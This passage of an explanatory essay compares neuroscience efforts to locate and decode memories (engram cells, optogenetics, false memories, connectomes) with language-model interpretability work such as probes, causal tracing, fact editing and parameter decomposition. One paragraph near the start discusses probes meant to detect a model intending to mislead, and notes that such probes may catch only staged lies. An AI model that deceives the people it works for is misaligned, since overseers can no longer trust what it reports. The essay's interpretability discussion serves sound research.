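Even a complete recording of a model's activations can show only that the information a probe finds is present, not that the model uses it. To test for use, researchers can remove or change the variable in the activations and check whether the output changes as expected. This is far easier in a model than in a brain, but researchers have to do it for each claim. Hu and colleagues complain that researchers were tempted to draw conclusions from probes without this step, an error of inference that better recording could not have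 prevented.

*Understanding Large Language Models* uses David Marr's three levels to describe what remains unexplained even with full access to a model. Marr, a neuroscientist, thought that understanding any information-processing system required knowing the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. People know a language model's hardware, matrix multiplications, and training objective completely, but they still fail to predict many of its abilities from them. Neuroscientists know less about the brain at every level, but they likewise had a nearly optimal decoder for place by 1998 and were still arguing decades later about how the hippocampus stores a memory.

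AI research has the same shortage of labels that held back human memory decoding. Labels are easy to get when the variable is visible in the input, such as the language of a text or the position of a chess piece, just as they are when a camera records a rat's position. The variables that matter most for safety, such as whether a model believes what it is writing or intends to mislead, are more like recollections, which researchers can't observe directly. To train a probe for deception, researchers need examples in which they already know that the model is deceiving someone, and they mostly get these by instructing it to lie or by building situations that encourage it to. A probe trained on these examples may detect deception in general, or it may detect only the staged kind, much as Chadwick's classifier recognised only three well-rehearsed film clips.

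## Intervention studies: finding engram cells and switching them on

The surest way to find out whether a brain uses the information in a group of neurons is to interfere with those neurons and watch what the animal does. Memory researchers began by cutting out pieces of brain, but for decades this taught them little about where any memory was stored. Since 2009 they have been able to target chosen cells, and have erased, triggered and planted particular memories in mice. The closest counterpart in AI is a line of experiments in which researchers find and rewrite single facts in language models.

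### Lashley's lesions

The German zoologist Richard Semon introduced the word "engram" in 1904. He proposed that an experience activates a set of cells and leaves a lasting change in them, and that part of the original situation can later reactivate the cells and bring the memory back. He refused to guess what the change consisted of. He considered it "a hopeless undertaking" to look for a molecular explanation with the knowledge of his time, as Josselyn and Tonegawa recount in *Memory engrams* (2020).

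Karl Lashley, an American psychologist, tried to find where in the brain learning leaves a physical change. He trained rats for many days to run a particular route through a maze, removed pieces of cortex that varied in size and location, and tested whether the rats still knew the route. Rats that lost more tissue remembered less, but it made no difference where the tissue came from. In a 1950 article looking back on 33 years of research, summarised in *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), he concluded that memories are spread throughout functional areas of the cortex and are not isolated connections between an input and an output. In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Lashley, Karl (1890-1958)*, he wrote that he sometimes felt "the necessary conclusion is that learning is just not possible".

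Lashley's method could not have found a memory stored in scattered cells. Suppose a memory depends on 1,000 cells spread evenly over the cortex. A lesion that removes 20% of the cortex destroys about 200 of them wherever the surgeon cuts, so the damage to the memory depends on the lesion's size and not its location, as Lashley found. To destroy all 1,000, he would have had to remove the entire cortex, which would impair a rat's performance in a maze for many reasons besides the lost memory.

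Josselyn and Tonegawa also suspect other problems with Lashley's experiments. A rat can solve a well-practised maze in several ways, so it may still have one strategy left after losing another. The cortex may also have been the wrong place to look for a memory of a route, since O'Keefe later found place cells in the hippocampus. Lashley's result reflected the limits of lesions as much as the nature of memory, but for decades it discouraged most researchers from trying to locate engrams.

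### Deleting a fear

Jin-Hee Han, Sheena Josselyn and their colleagues, in *Selective erasure of a fear memory* (2009), avoided having to find the cells by influencing which ones the memory would use. They worked on the lateral amygdala, which is essential for learned fear. Neurons there with more of the protein CREB are easier to excite and more likely to take part in a new memory. In normal mice, neurons given extra CREB were about three times as likely as their neighbours to be active during a fear memory.

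The experimenters used a virus to give extra CREB to a small, random set of neurons. The virus also made those neurons, and no others, vulnerable to diphtheria toxin. They then taught the mice to fear a tone by pairing it with a foot shock. Frightened mice freeze, so the experimenters measured the memory by how much the mice froze when they heard the tone. After a first test, they injected the toxin, which killed the neurons with extra CREB.

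According to *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2013), the mice froze little at the tone 2, 5 and 12 days after the injection. Other mice lost a similar share of the region's neurons, under 15%, but those neurons had no extra CREB, and the mice still remembered. The treated mice could learn to fear the tone again and kept fears acquired before they received the virus, so their amygdala still worked. The neurons that mattered for this one memory were therefore a small minority that surgery could not have removed selectively.

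The experiment is weaker evidence about where memories are naturally stored, because Han's team had biased the competition between neurons in advance and so knew which ones to target.

### Tagging cells and switching them on

Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, used the mouse's own neural activity to choose which cells to stimulate. They worked in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where only 2–4% of the main cells are active when the mouse is in any one place. Their method has four steps.

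1. Neurons switch on a gene called *c-fos* after they have been very active. The experimenters bred mice in which the same switch also starts the production of a second protein, which can turn on any gene that carries a matching control sequence.

2. They injected a virus carrying such a gene. It contains the instructions for channelrhodopsin-2, a protein that makes a neuron fire when blue light reaches it.

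3. A drug in the mouse's food, doxycycline, blocks the whole system. The experimenters withdrew the drug for two days, gave the mouse shocks in chamber B, and then returned the drug to its food. Only neurons that were active while the drug was absent became light-sensitive.

4. They put the mouse in chamber A, where it had never had a shock, shone light into its dentate gyrus through an optical fibre, and measured how much it froze.

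The mice froze about 15% of the time with the light on and very little with it off. Mice that return to the place where they were shocked typically freeze about 60% of the time. Liu and colleagues suspected that two days without the drug had also tagged many cells unrelated to the shock. When they shortened this period to one day, which at least halved the tagging of unrelated cells, freezing rose to about 25%. When they instead lit both sides of the brain, freezing rose to about 35%.

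Control groups ruled out simpler explanations. Twelve mice went through the same procedure without a shock, and twelve others had a tag that glowed but did not make their cells respond to light. Neither group froze more when the light was on. Five more mice had cells tagged in a harmless chamber C before they received shocks in chamber B. Shining light on the cells tagged in C did not make these mice freeze, although they had learned to fear B. The effect therefore depended on which cells the light activated.

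This result came more than a century after Semon's idea, but for most of that time researchers lacked the necessary tools. They first made neurons light-sensitive in 2002 and began using channelrhodopsin-2 for this in 2005. Mark Mayford's laboratory published the tagging method in 2007. Once researchers had both tools, they needed only five years to switch on a memory.

To silence the cells instead, experimenters tag them with a protein that inhibits neurons when exposed to light. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a review from March 2026, describes an experiment in which silencing tagged dentate gyrus cells during recall reduced the mice's fear.

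### False memories

In 2013 Ramirez, Liu and colleagues used the method to give mice a memory of something that had not happened. Each mouse explored chamber A without being shocked, and the dentate gyrus cells active there became light-sensitive. The next day it received shocks in chamber B while light reactivated the cells from A. Eight mice treated this way later froze in A but not in chamber C. Six control mice went through the same procedure with a tag that did not respond to light, and they did not freeze more in A. Science in the Classroom's *Implanting false memories* is an annotated version of the paper.

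The false memory also affected where mice chose to go. Given two compartments, they avoided the one whose cells the experimenters had reactivated during the shocks. The false memory weakened the true one too, since mice with the false memory froze less in chamber B than the controls did.

The procedure failed in CA1, a nearby part of the hippocampus. The cells active in chambers A and C overlapped by about 30% there, compared with about 1% in the dentate gyrus, so tagging cells in CA1 distinguishes the chambers less well. The light may also have pulsed at the wrong rate. According to *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed*, four pulses a second work better in CA1 than the 20 that worked in the dentate gyrus. A failed reactivation can therefore mean that the experimenters chose the wrong cells, or that they chose the right cells but stimulated them in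 the wrong way.

Josselyn and Tonegawa describe a more artificial experiment, in which the mice had no relevant experience. Experimenters stimulated the structure that handles a particular odour, together with a brain pathway for either reward or punishment. When the mice later smelled the real odour for the first time, they approached or avoided it accordingly.

### Memories that only light can recall

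An experiment from Tonegawa's laboratory in 2015 showed that a memory can survive even when an animal behaves as if it has forgotten. Mice learned to fear a chamber and immediately received anisomycin, a drug that blocks protein production and so keeps a memory from stabilising. The next day they froze much less in that chamber than mice given salt water. A day later, in a different chamber, the experimenters shone light on the tagged cells, and the two groups froze equally. On the third day the anisomycin group returned to the original chamber and still showed amnesia.

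Josselyn and Tonegawa call this a silent engram. Light could still bring the memory back eight days after training, but returning the mice to the chamber could not. Engram cells normally have stronger synapses after learning, and more of the small outgrowths on which many synapses sit. The engram cells of the amnesic mice had neither, but they were still more likely to connect to tagged cells in the next region than to untagged ones. The experimenters proposed that the pattern of connections holds the memory, and that stronger synapses matter mainly for retrieving it. If so, a wiring diagram might contain much of what someone would need to read a memory.

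Silent engrams also complicate claims of erasure, because an animal that stops showing a memory may have lost it or may only be unable to recall it. Han's team had killed the cells, so nobody could test whether light would have brought the fear back. Their result shows that recall needed those cells, which is a slightly weaker claim than the "erasure" in their title.

### Engram research since 2022

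Later work has made engrams look more widely distributed and more changeable. *Brain-wide mapping* found engram cells for a single fear memory in many regions of the mouse brain. Lashley was therefore partly right. The memory was spread out, but over particular cells rather than evenly through the tissue.

The *c-fos* method tags cells for anything they respond to over a day or more. *Deconstruction of a Memory Engram Reveals Distinct Ensembles Recruited at Learning*, published in February 2025, used a tag that requires blue light as well as activity, so the experimenters could choose when to tag cells. They identified separate groups of cells within what the older method would have treated as one engram. When they reactivated tagged cells in CA1 with yellow light, the mice froze.

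The 2026 review of the dentate gyrus covers several studies of how engrams age. New neurons keep growing in that region in adult mice, and they gradually make an engram less specific, so a mouse also comes to fear similar places. When experimenters prevented this growth, the memory stayed precise. In another study, experimenters used light to recover memories that mice had formed in infancy and since forgotten.

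*Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration*, a review from September 2026, points out that light stimulation also changes the excitability and synapses of untagged neurons in the region, so engram cells may not be responsible for the whole effect. Liu's control groups make it unlikely that this explains the main result, but the exact amount of freezing is hard to interpret.

### Control without decoding

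These experiments are impressive for locating memories and controlling them, but none of them decoded a memory. Liu's team knew that the tagged cells were linked to fear of chamber B because they had put the mouse in chamber B and shocked it. If a colleague gave them a tagged mouse without telling them what it had learned, they could switch on the light, see the mouse freeze, and might reasonably guess that the memory was frightening. But they wouldn't know whether it concerned a chamber, a smell or another mouse.

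The light pulses also activate all the tagged cells at once, without reproducing the order or rates at which they fired during the experience. The experimenters don't need to know those details, because the rest of the mouse's brain turns this crude signal into a response.

The odour experiment came closer to writing in the brain's own code, since the experimenters already knew which structure handled which odour. But this code is unusually simple, because each odour has a known physical structure near the start of the smell pathway. Nobody has a comparable map for the dentate gyrus. In 2020, eight years after Tonegawa's laboratory had learned to switch on an engram, Josselyn and Tonegawa still listed how an engram stores information as an open question.

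### When silencing gives the wrong answer

Conclusions about where a memory is stored can also be wrong, even when an intervention has a large and repeatable effect. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) studied zebra finches, songbirds in which each adult male sings one learned song. The researchers used a drug to temporarily silence neurons in Nif, an area that sends signals to the main song-producing area, HVC. Within about 20 minutes of the injection, the five birds were singing again, but their songs were as variable and unstructured as those of young birds just starting to learn. This seems to show that Nif contains part of the song.

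In five other birds, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif permanently. These birds did not sing on the first day. When they started again two days after surgery, their songs were about the same as before. They had not practised in the meantime, so they could not have relearned the song with another part of the brain.

The same thing happened in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Temporarily silencing the motor cortex badly disrupted the skill. Otchy and colleagues then destroyed the motor cortex in one of these rats, and ten days later it performed as well as ever.

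To explain the difference, the researchers recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side of the brain. They tried this in 11 birds and destroyed enough of Nif in four. HVC's resting activity collapsed, then recovered over several hours. The birds' first songs, little more than an hour after the damage, were partly garbled, but their singing was back to normal by the second day.

Suppose, for example, that a neuron in HVC fires when its input reaches 10. It receives 8 from the previous neuron in the song sequence and 4 from Nif, 12 in total, so it fires on time. Without Nif it receives only 8, and the sequence breaks. If the neuron then gradually lowers its threshold to 7, the sequence runs again. In this example the song was in HVC all along, and Nif only helped the neurons reach their thresholds. Otchy and colleagues simulated a chain of neurons that adjust their own excitability,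 and the chain recovered in much this way.

Shorter disturbances may not have the same effect. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* (2025) reports that 200-millisecond flashes of light on the ends of Nif's fibres in HVC did not noticeably change the songs of four birds. Recovery of the song also does not prove that brain activity has returned to normal. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of HVC's inhibitory neurons. The birds' songs were severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then became very similar to the originals, but some HVC activity was still abnormal.

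Interventions can also make an important part look unimportant. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, trained mice to wait before making a movement. While a mouse waits, neurons in the front of the cortex on both sides hold the plan. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned afterward to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not return before the wait ended. Each side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. An experimenter who silenced only one side at a time might have concluded that neither mattered much.

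Hu and colleagues use the finches to distinguish causal relevance from causal role. Silencing Nif showed that it was relevant to singing, but not whether it stored the song, timed it, or merely kept HVC excitable. Distinguishing between these roles required combining different interventions with recordings from the area downstream.

### Locating and editing facts in language models

A fact stored in a language model's weights is a natural counterpart to an engram. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to try to locate such facts.

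They gave GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it continues with "Seattle", and saved all the activations. They then ran the prompt again with random noise added to the model's representation of "The Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely. They repeated this noisy run many times, each time restoring the activations at a single word and layer to their saved values, and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

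This resembles the amnesia experiment, since it looks for the place where an artificial intervention can bring back a missing memory. Across more than a thousand facts, the intervention worked best in two places. One was in the late layers at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to produce its answer anyway. The more interesting one was in the middle layers, at the last part of the subject's name, and mostly involved components called MLP layers.

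Meng and colleagues then treated the second half of an MLP layer as a lookup table. Its weights form a matrix W, which turns a pattern k that identifies the subject into a pattern v that carries information about it, so that v = Wk. To change the fact about a subject with pattern k*, they first searched for a pattern v* that would make the model give the new answer. Then they changed the weights. In a simplified form, the new matrix W′ treats any pattern k as follows:

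W′k = Wk + (v* − Wk*) × (k*·k)/(k*·k*).

The dot means multiplying two patterns element by element and adding the results, which measures how much they overlap. For the edited subject, k equals k*, so the fraction is 1 and the output is v*. For a subject whose pattern does not overlap with k*, the fraction is 0 and nothing changes. If another subject's pattern overlaps with k* half as much as k* overlaps with itself, half of the change also applies to that subject. The full method reduces this side effect by accounting for which patterns are common in ordinary text.

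The edits worked well in Meng and colleagues' tests. The edited model could give the new answer to differently worded questions, and its answers about neighbouring facts mostly stayed the same. This looked like good evidence that causal tracing had found where the facts were stored.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing identifies the best layers to edit. For each fact, they measured how strongly causal tracing pointed to each layer, then tried editing the fact at each layer. The two results were almost unrelated. Some layers were better to edit than others, but causal tracing did not identify them, and edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had not detected the fact.

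This is likely because each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input. An edit at one layer can add enough of the new answer to outweigh the old one, wherever the old one came from. Changing an answer by editing a layer is therefore weak evidence that the original answer was stored there. Similarly, Ramirez's team could give mice a false memory of fear in chamber A without finding or removing anything the mice already knew about the chamber.

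Later studies also found that the old fact can remain in a model after an edit. In 2023, Vaidehi Patil, Hase and Mohit Bansal reported recovering supposedly deleted facts from an edited model 38% of the time, partly by looking for traces of them in its middle layers. These facts resemble silent engrams, because the usual question no longer retrieves them but a more direct method does.

By 2025 the edits themselves looked less reliable. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Wanli Yang and colleagues tested editing methods on realistic question answering and found an average success rate of 38.5%, compared with 96.8% in earlier evaluations. The gap arose mainly because earlier evaluations gave the model the correct preceding words at each step of its answer, so it never had to build on its own mistakes. The methods also performed very poorly after 1,000 successive edits to one model.

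*AlphaEdit* (2025), by Junfeng Fang and colleagues, deals with the leakage between facts. They put the patterns for the facts to be preserved in the columns of a matrix K₀, then choose a change Δ to the weights such that ΔK₀ is approximately zero, so the edit has almost no effect on those facts. This improved existing editing methods by an average of 36.7% and made long series of edits much less damaging. The method does not require knowing how the model originally stored the fact, so better editing of this kind need not mean better understanding of the model.

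### What exact reruns make possible

Several difficulties in the mouse experiments don't arise in a language model. Liu's team had to compare groups of animals because a mouse cannot go through the same training twice, once with a shock and once without. An AI researcher can run the same prompt through the same model twice, changing a single activation, and attribute any difference in the output to that change. The researcher can also choose exactly which activation to change, whereas in mice the two-day tagging period picks up unrelated cells and the light spills onto neighbouring ones.

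In a model, researchers can also separate direct from indirect effects. They can remove a component's output while holding everything downstream at its values from the normal run, then release the downstream parts one at a time. This method would have settled the songbird question, and the equivalent experiment in a model might take an afternoon. Otchy and colleagues could not hold HVC in its normal state while they silenced Nif. They had to operate on 11 birds and follow the four successful cases for days.

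A model can compensate for a removed component within a single run, although its weights do not change during a test and so it cannot recover overnight as HVC did. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda removed individual attention heads, which move information from one part of a text to another, from models of several families and sizes. Later components often made up for part of the loss, but the amount varied greatly from prompt to prompt, and sometimes they overcompensated.

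Part of this self-repair is arithmetic. Before a model chooses its next word, it divides the running total by a measure of the total's size. Suppose the total has two components, (4, 3), and the correct word's score is the first component divided by the total's length. The length is 5, so the score is 4/5, or 0.8. If one head contributed (2, 1), it seems to account for 2/5, or 0.4, of the 0.8. Without the head, the total is (2, 2), its length is 2.83, and the score is 0.71. The score falls by only 0.09 because what remains is divided by a smaller length.

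Rushing and Nanda also found small groups of neurons that normally cancel part of a head's contribution and cancel less once the head is removed. In both cases, a researcher who only removed the head and looked at the output would underestimate what the head normally does. Free access helps a lot here because the researcher can also measure the head's direct contribution and compare the two numbers.

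Redundancy of the kind that Li and colleagues found in mice is harder to rule out. If either of two heads can do a job, removing one has no effect, so researchers have to remove both to see what they do. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, and testing all 719,400 pairs is feasible. But there are about 287 million groups of three, and current models are much larger, so researchers need some idea of which components might substitute for each other.

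They also have to decide how to replace whatever they remove. They can set an activation to zero, to its average value, or to its value on another prompt, and each choice puts the rest of the model in a different and possibly unnatural state. Hu and colleagues cite work showing that the results of restoring activations, as in causal tracing, can depend on how the experimenters disrupted the prompt and measured recovery. They recommend that researchers first state what operation they think a component performs, then predict where and when an intervention should have an effect and what it should leave unchanged. For instance, a claim that Nif stores the song would imply that removing Nif causes lasting damage, so the birds' recovery would count against it.

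## Structural studies: complete wiring diagrams and complete weights

Researchers make a detailed connectome, or wiring diagram, from a dead brain, whereas recordings and interventions need a living one. They cut the tissue into very thin slices, photograph each with an electron microscope, and trace every neuron from one picture to the next. If memories are lasting changes in connections, a detailed enough connectome should contain them, and someone who knew how to read it could recover a memory without watching the animal behave. A model's weights amount to a finished connectome, so AI researchers start with what connectome researchers are still trying to get.

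### A complete map of a worm

In 1986, John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published the first connectome to cover nearly an entire nervous system, that of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. It has 302 neurons and several thousand synapses. Every worm has the same neurons, connected in much the same way. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* describes a major gap in the map, in the nerve cord along the worm's belly, which earlier researchers had filled by assuming that a few traced neurons were typical of the rest.

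The map helped researchers work out simple circuits. Martin Chalfie and colleagues used the wiring to pick out neurons that make a worm back away from a touch, then killed them with a laser and watched the reflex change. In 2017 Gang Yan and colleagues calculated from the wiring which neurons a worm needs to control its muscles. Their list included PDB, a neuron with no previously known role in movement, and worms bent abnormally after the researchers destroyed it.

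Predicting how activity spreads from neuron to neuron is harder than predicting which neurons matter for a behaviour. Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured this spread directly in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They bred worms whose neurons respond to light, stimulated one neuron at a time, and filmed the activity of the others. Using 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

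They then simulated the same experiment using the connectome. They took the strength of each connection from the anatomy, estimated from gene activity whether it was excitatory or inhibitory, and used standard assumptions about timing. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but the overall fit was poor. The simulation's R² was below 0, which means its predictions were worse than guessing the average response every time.

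One reason is that anatomy often leaves the strength and sign of a connection unclear. The neuron AFD, for example, has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with one chemical, but it excites AIY with another. To see how much this mattered, Randi and colleagues fitted the simulation's strengths and signs to their measurements, without adding connections missing from the map. The fit improved but was still poor.

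The map also leaves out signals that bypass synapses. Neurons can release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells they do not touch. When Randi and colleagues stimulated RID, a neuron with few and weak outgoing connections, many other neurons responded, including three types that would not be expected to respond based on the wiring. In mutant worms that mostly lack this kind of signalling, those three responses shrank or disappeared. The mutants' activity also matched the wiring diagram somewhat better overall. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way, and the signals were often as fast as synaptic ones.

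Some of the mismatch may come from the experiment, because the modified worms moved at less than a quarter of the normal speed, or from the simulation, whose assumptions about timing could be wrong. But many pairs of neurons joined by a synapse showed no response, and that finding does not depend on the simulation. Responses also varied between trials and between worms, sometimes switching from excitation to inhibition, so a fixed map could not have predicted them all. Thirty-seven years after the wiring diagram appeared, the measured signals were the best predictor of the worm's spontaneous activity.

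Later models have worked around these gaps. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* covers only a core group of neurons involved in moving forward and backward, and compares simulated responses with measured ones. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* does not simulate signals sent outside synapses, and the groups of neurons it identifies differ from those in the measured map.

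### From the fly's wiring to its vision

The next complete connectome of an adult brain did not appear until 2024, when the FlyWire consortium published one for a fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. A few weeks earlier, *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), by Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues, had shown that wiring can predict activity much better in the fly than it had in the worm. The researchers used earlier maps of the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, and proceeded in four steps.

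1. They built an artificial network with the fly's wiring. It had about 45,000 neurons of 64 types, arranged in a repeating grid like the fly's eye. The number of synapses between two neurons set the relative strength of their connection, and knowledge of the chemicals that each type uses set the sign.

2. They left the rest open, such as how quickly each type of neuron reacts and how strong a single synapse is. Neurons of the same type shared these values, so there were only 734 unknowns.

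3. They trained the network to detect motion in video clips, adjusting the unknowns but not the wiring. No recordings of fly neurons went into the training.

4. They compared the activity of the model's neurons with measurements from 26 earlier studies of real flies, and found that they agreed. Neurons known to prefer a particular direction of movement, for instance, preferred it in the model as well.

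This success needed much more than the wiring. The researchers also knew the signs of the connections, and the eye's repeating structure kept the number of unknowns manageable. Above all, they knew that this part of the brain detects motion, so they could train the network to do the same. Training from different random starting points led to different solutions, and the networks that detected motion best also tended to match the fly best. If the researchers had known the wiring but not the task, they could not have found the right values for the unknowns. Someone trying to read a memory is in that position, because they don't know what the memory contains.

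Lappalainen's team also found that their strategy works better when each neuron connects to few others, as in biological brains. Ordinary AI models don't meet this condition because nearly all of their weights are nonzero.

Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the whole fly brain and got useful predictions without training the model on any task. They used the same simple equations for every neuron, so the neurons differed only in their connections and in whether they excited or inhibited others. When they activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, activity reached the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. This reflex is strong and inborn, with a short path from sense to muscle, advantages that most memories lack.

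### A cubic millimetre of mouse

In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The tissue contains more than 200,000 cells, roughly half of them neurons, and about 523 million synapses. The researchers had earlier recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the region while the mouse watched videos. This let them compare wiring and activity in the same tissue, and they found that neurons that respond to similar visual features are more likely to connect.

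But the tracing is far from finished. Software follows the neurons through the images but makes mistakes that people have to correct by hand. Sven Dorkenwald of the Allen Institute, who helped produce the fly and mouse maps, said in a late 2025 panel discussion (Brain Inspired, *BI 227 Decoding Memories*, 2025) that people had made 1.5 million corrections to the mouse data and were only about 2% of the way through. An audience member put the cost at about $1,000 per neuron. At that price, correcting a map of the mouse brain's 70 million neurons would cost $70 billion. Michał Januszewski of Google Research replied that newer methods could be a hundred times cheaper, which would still put the total at $700 million.

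### Reading a song from a bird's brain

In *Reading the Book of Memory* (2009), Sebastian Seung proposed a direct test of whether anyone can read a memory from a connectome. The test suits memories of sequences, such as a zebra finch's song. Many neurons in HVC, the main song-producing area, each fire one short burst at a particular moment in the song. One theory is that they form a chain, in which each group of neurons triggers the next. If so, the order of the song is in the wiring even when the bird is silent or dead.

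Suppose a researcher traces five neurons, numbers them as they turn up in the images, and finds four strong connections: 3 to 1, 1 to 5, 5 to 2, and 2 to 4. Only one order has each neuron leading to the next: 3, 1, 5, 2, 4. The neurons should fire in that order. In a real brain, each link would contain many neurons and there would be stray connections, so a computer would have to search for the order that best fits a chain. If no order fits well, the theory is wrong, or at least incomplete.

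The order would give only the song's timing. To recover the sound, researchers would also have to trace the connections from each link to the motor areas and on to the muscles. Januszewski imagines a program that takes in images of the whole song pathway and produces an audio file that matches the bird's song. The finch is a good subject because it learns one song for life, and because researchers can check the program's output against a recording made before the bird's death.

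Aspirational Neuroscience, a community run by Kenneth Hayworth, has offered $100,000 to anyone who decodes a "non-trivial" memory from a static map of synapses. In July 2025, Carboncopies Foundation's *Nominations for the 2025 Memory Decoding Prize* (2025) announced a discussion of candidate papers, with awards to follow in November. The $100,000 was still on offer in December, and it is unclear whether anyone has claimed it since.

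### Obstacles to decoding a memory

In November 2025, a panel of five researchers who work on connectomes or brain simulation discussed the question in the title of Middlebrooks (2025), *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections?* Several of the obstacles they raised are measurement problems. Corrections are expensive, and researchers have no independent way to check a connectome because they treat it as the ground truth. An audience member cited a lecture in which a loss of just 4% of synapses was associated with severe memory problems. Dorkenwald worried that current maps may not be accurate even to within 4%.

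Brains also differ for reasons unrelated to memory. Researchers have usually had only one connectome of each kind, so they cannot tell which differences come from learning, which from ordinary variation and which from tracing errors. Januszewski thought they could train many animals on different combinations of signals and rewards, predict from each connectome what the animal had learned, and count how often the predictions were right. They could then show that their predictions were better than chance without understanding every source of variation.

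Better maps would not solve the remaining problems. Dorkenwald doubted that anyone could read a memory from a mouse even with its whole connectome. Helene Schmidt, who studies the wiring of the hippocampus, said that researchers do not know exactly which connections hold the memory of a path. Several models describe how the hippocampus might store such a memory, and she wants the connectome partly to find out which is right. Hayworth pointed out that memories may not leave a visible mark on the synapses in the fly's main centre for learning about smells, so researchers might have to count receptor molecules instead.

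An audience member asked whether it would be cheating to record the neurons first, since she could not see how else to learn what each one represents. Dorkenwald agreed that recordings are necessary for most of the brain. The exceptions are circuits close to the senses or muscles, where researchers can work out what a neuron represents by following its connections. Another audience member suggested a test that includes recordings. Researchers would record ten place cells, map the wiring between them, and tell the decoder where one fires. The decoder would then have to work out the locations for the other nine.

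The panel did not settle on what "non-trivial" means. Dorkenwald said researchers can already see in a fly's wiring what it has learned about smells, but he doubted that this would impress friends at a dinner table. He would start with whether a mouse had learned to turn left or right in a maze, a single bit of information. Researchers can already do far more with engram cells in living mice, although that work relies on the rest of the brain to interpret the memory.

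All five panellists guessed that someone would decode a non-trivial memory within about five years, though Januszewski's guess was conditional on researchers actually starting the work. Middlebrooks, who chaired the discussion, guessed more than 30 years. The panellists know the technology better than he does, but they were speaking at an event devoted to the prize, and some of them build the tools needed to win it. Dorkenwald said a first success was most likely in the finch's song region, but he also guessed that this region lacks the simple chain the proposal relies on.

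### What exact weights make unnecessary

An AI model has none of these measurement problems, because its weights are exact, all signals travel through the listed connections, and there are no tracing errors to correct. Anyone with the weights can compute the effect of any unit on any other to within rounding error, whereas Randi and colleagues could not predict how one worm neuron would affect another.

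The worm is therefore a poor precedent for AI, because its map lacks much of what determines activity, while a model's weights include all of it. Even with a perfect mouse connectome, researchers would still need to know which connections to look at, what the parts represent and which theory to test. Those problems are more relevant to AI.

For very small models, researchers have solved these problems. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer language-model-style network adds two numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by 113. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use it to illustrate how alien a learned method can be. The network had not learned to carry digits as people do. It turned each number into waves and combined them with a rule from trigonometry:

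cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

The network then scored each possible answer c by summing cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over a few whole numbers k, called frequencies. The score is highest when c is correct, because every cosine is then 1.

Using several frequencies separates the right answer from its neighbours more clearly than using one. On a clock face, where 12 replaces 113, 7 + 8 gives 3. With k = 1, the answer 3 scores 1, and its neighbours 2 and 4 score only slightly less, at 0.87. With k = 5, the answer 3 again scores 1, but its neighbours score −0.87. Adding the scores for both frequencies gives 2 for the right answer and 0 for each neighbour.

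Nanda's team found the frequencies partly by analysing the weights, and confirmed that they mattered by removing them. This is close to a complete account, but the task was unusually easy to analyse. It has a single exact rule and only 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, so the researchers could check every one. Nobody can list all the inputs to a language model or write down the rule it is supposed to follow.

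### Splitting weights into parts

In larger models, researchers first have to decide what the parts are. Sharkey and colleagues note that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, and that whole layers are too coarse. Parameter decomposition is a way to find better parts in the weights themselves. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each of which writes one pattern to its output to the extent that another pattern is present in its input.

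The difficulty is that the same matrix can be split in many ways. Suppose a matrix copies two numbers, x and y. It can be split into a piece that copies x and a piece that copies y. It can also be split into a piece that writes the average of x and y to both places and a piece that adds half their difference to the first place and subtracts it from the second. Both pairs add up to the same matrix. If x or y is zero in every input, the first split is simpler, because each input needs only one piece. If x and y are always equal or opposite, the second split is simpler for the same reason. The weights are identical in both cases, so we can tell which split is better only by looking at the inputs.

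Dan Braun and colleagues introduced this kind of method in January 2025, and Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues reduced the computation it required that June. Both groups worked mainly with toy models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) were the first to apply it to a whole language model, except for the matrices that turn words into activations and back. The model had four layers and 67 million weights, somewhat more than the number of synapses in a fruit fly.

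Their method searches for pieces that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. Removing any combination of the unneeded pieces must also leave the output unchanged. If two pieces push the output equally hard in opposite directions, removing both has no effect, so a looser test would count neither as necessary. The stricter rule counts both, because removing only one changes the output. This rule also prevents the method from creating a separate piece for every training example, which would reproduce the model's answers without showing how it works.

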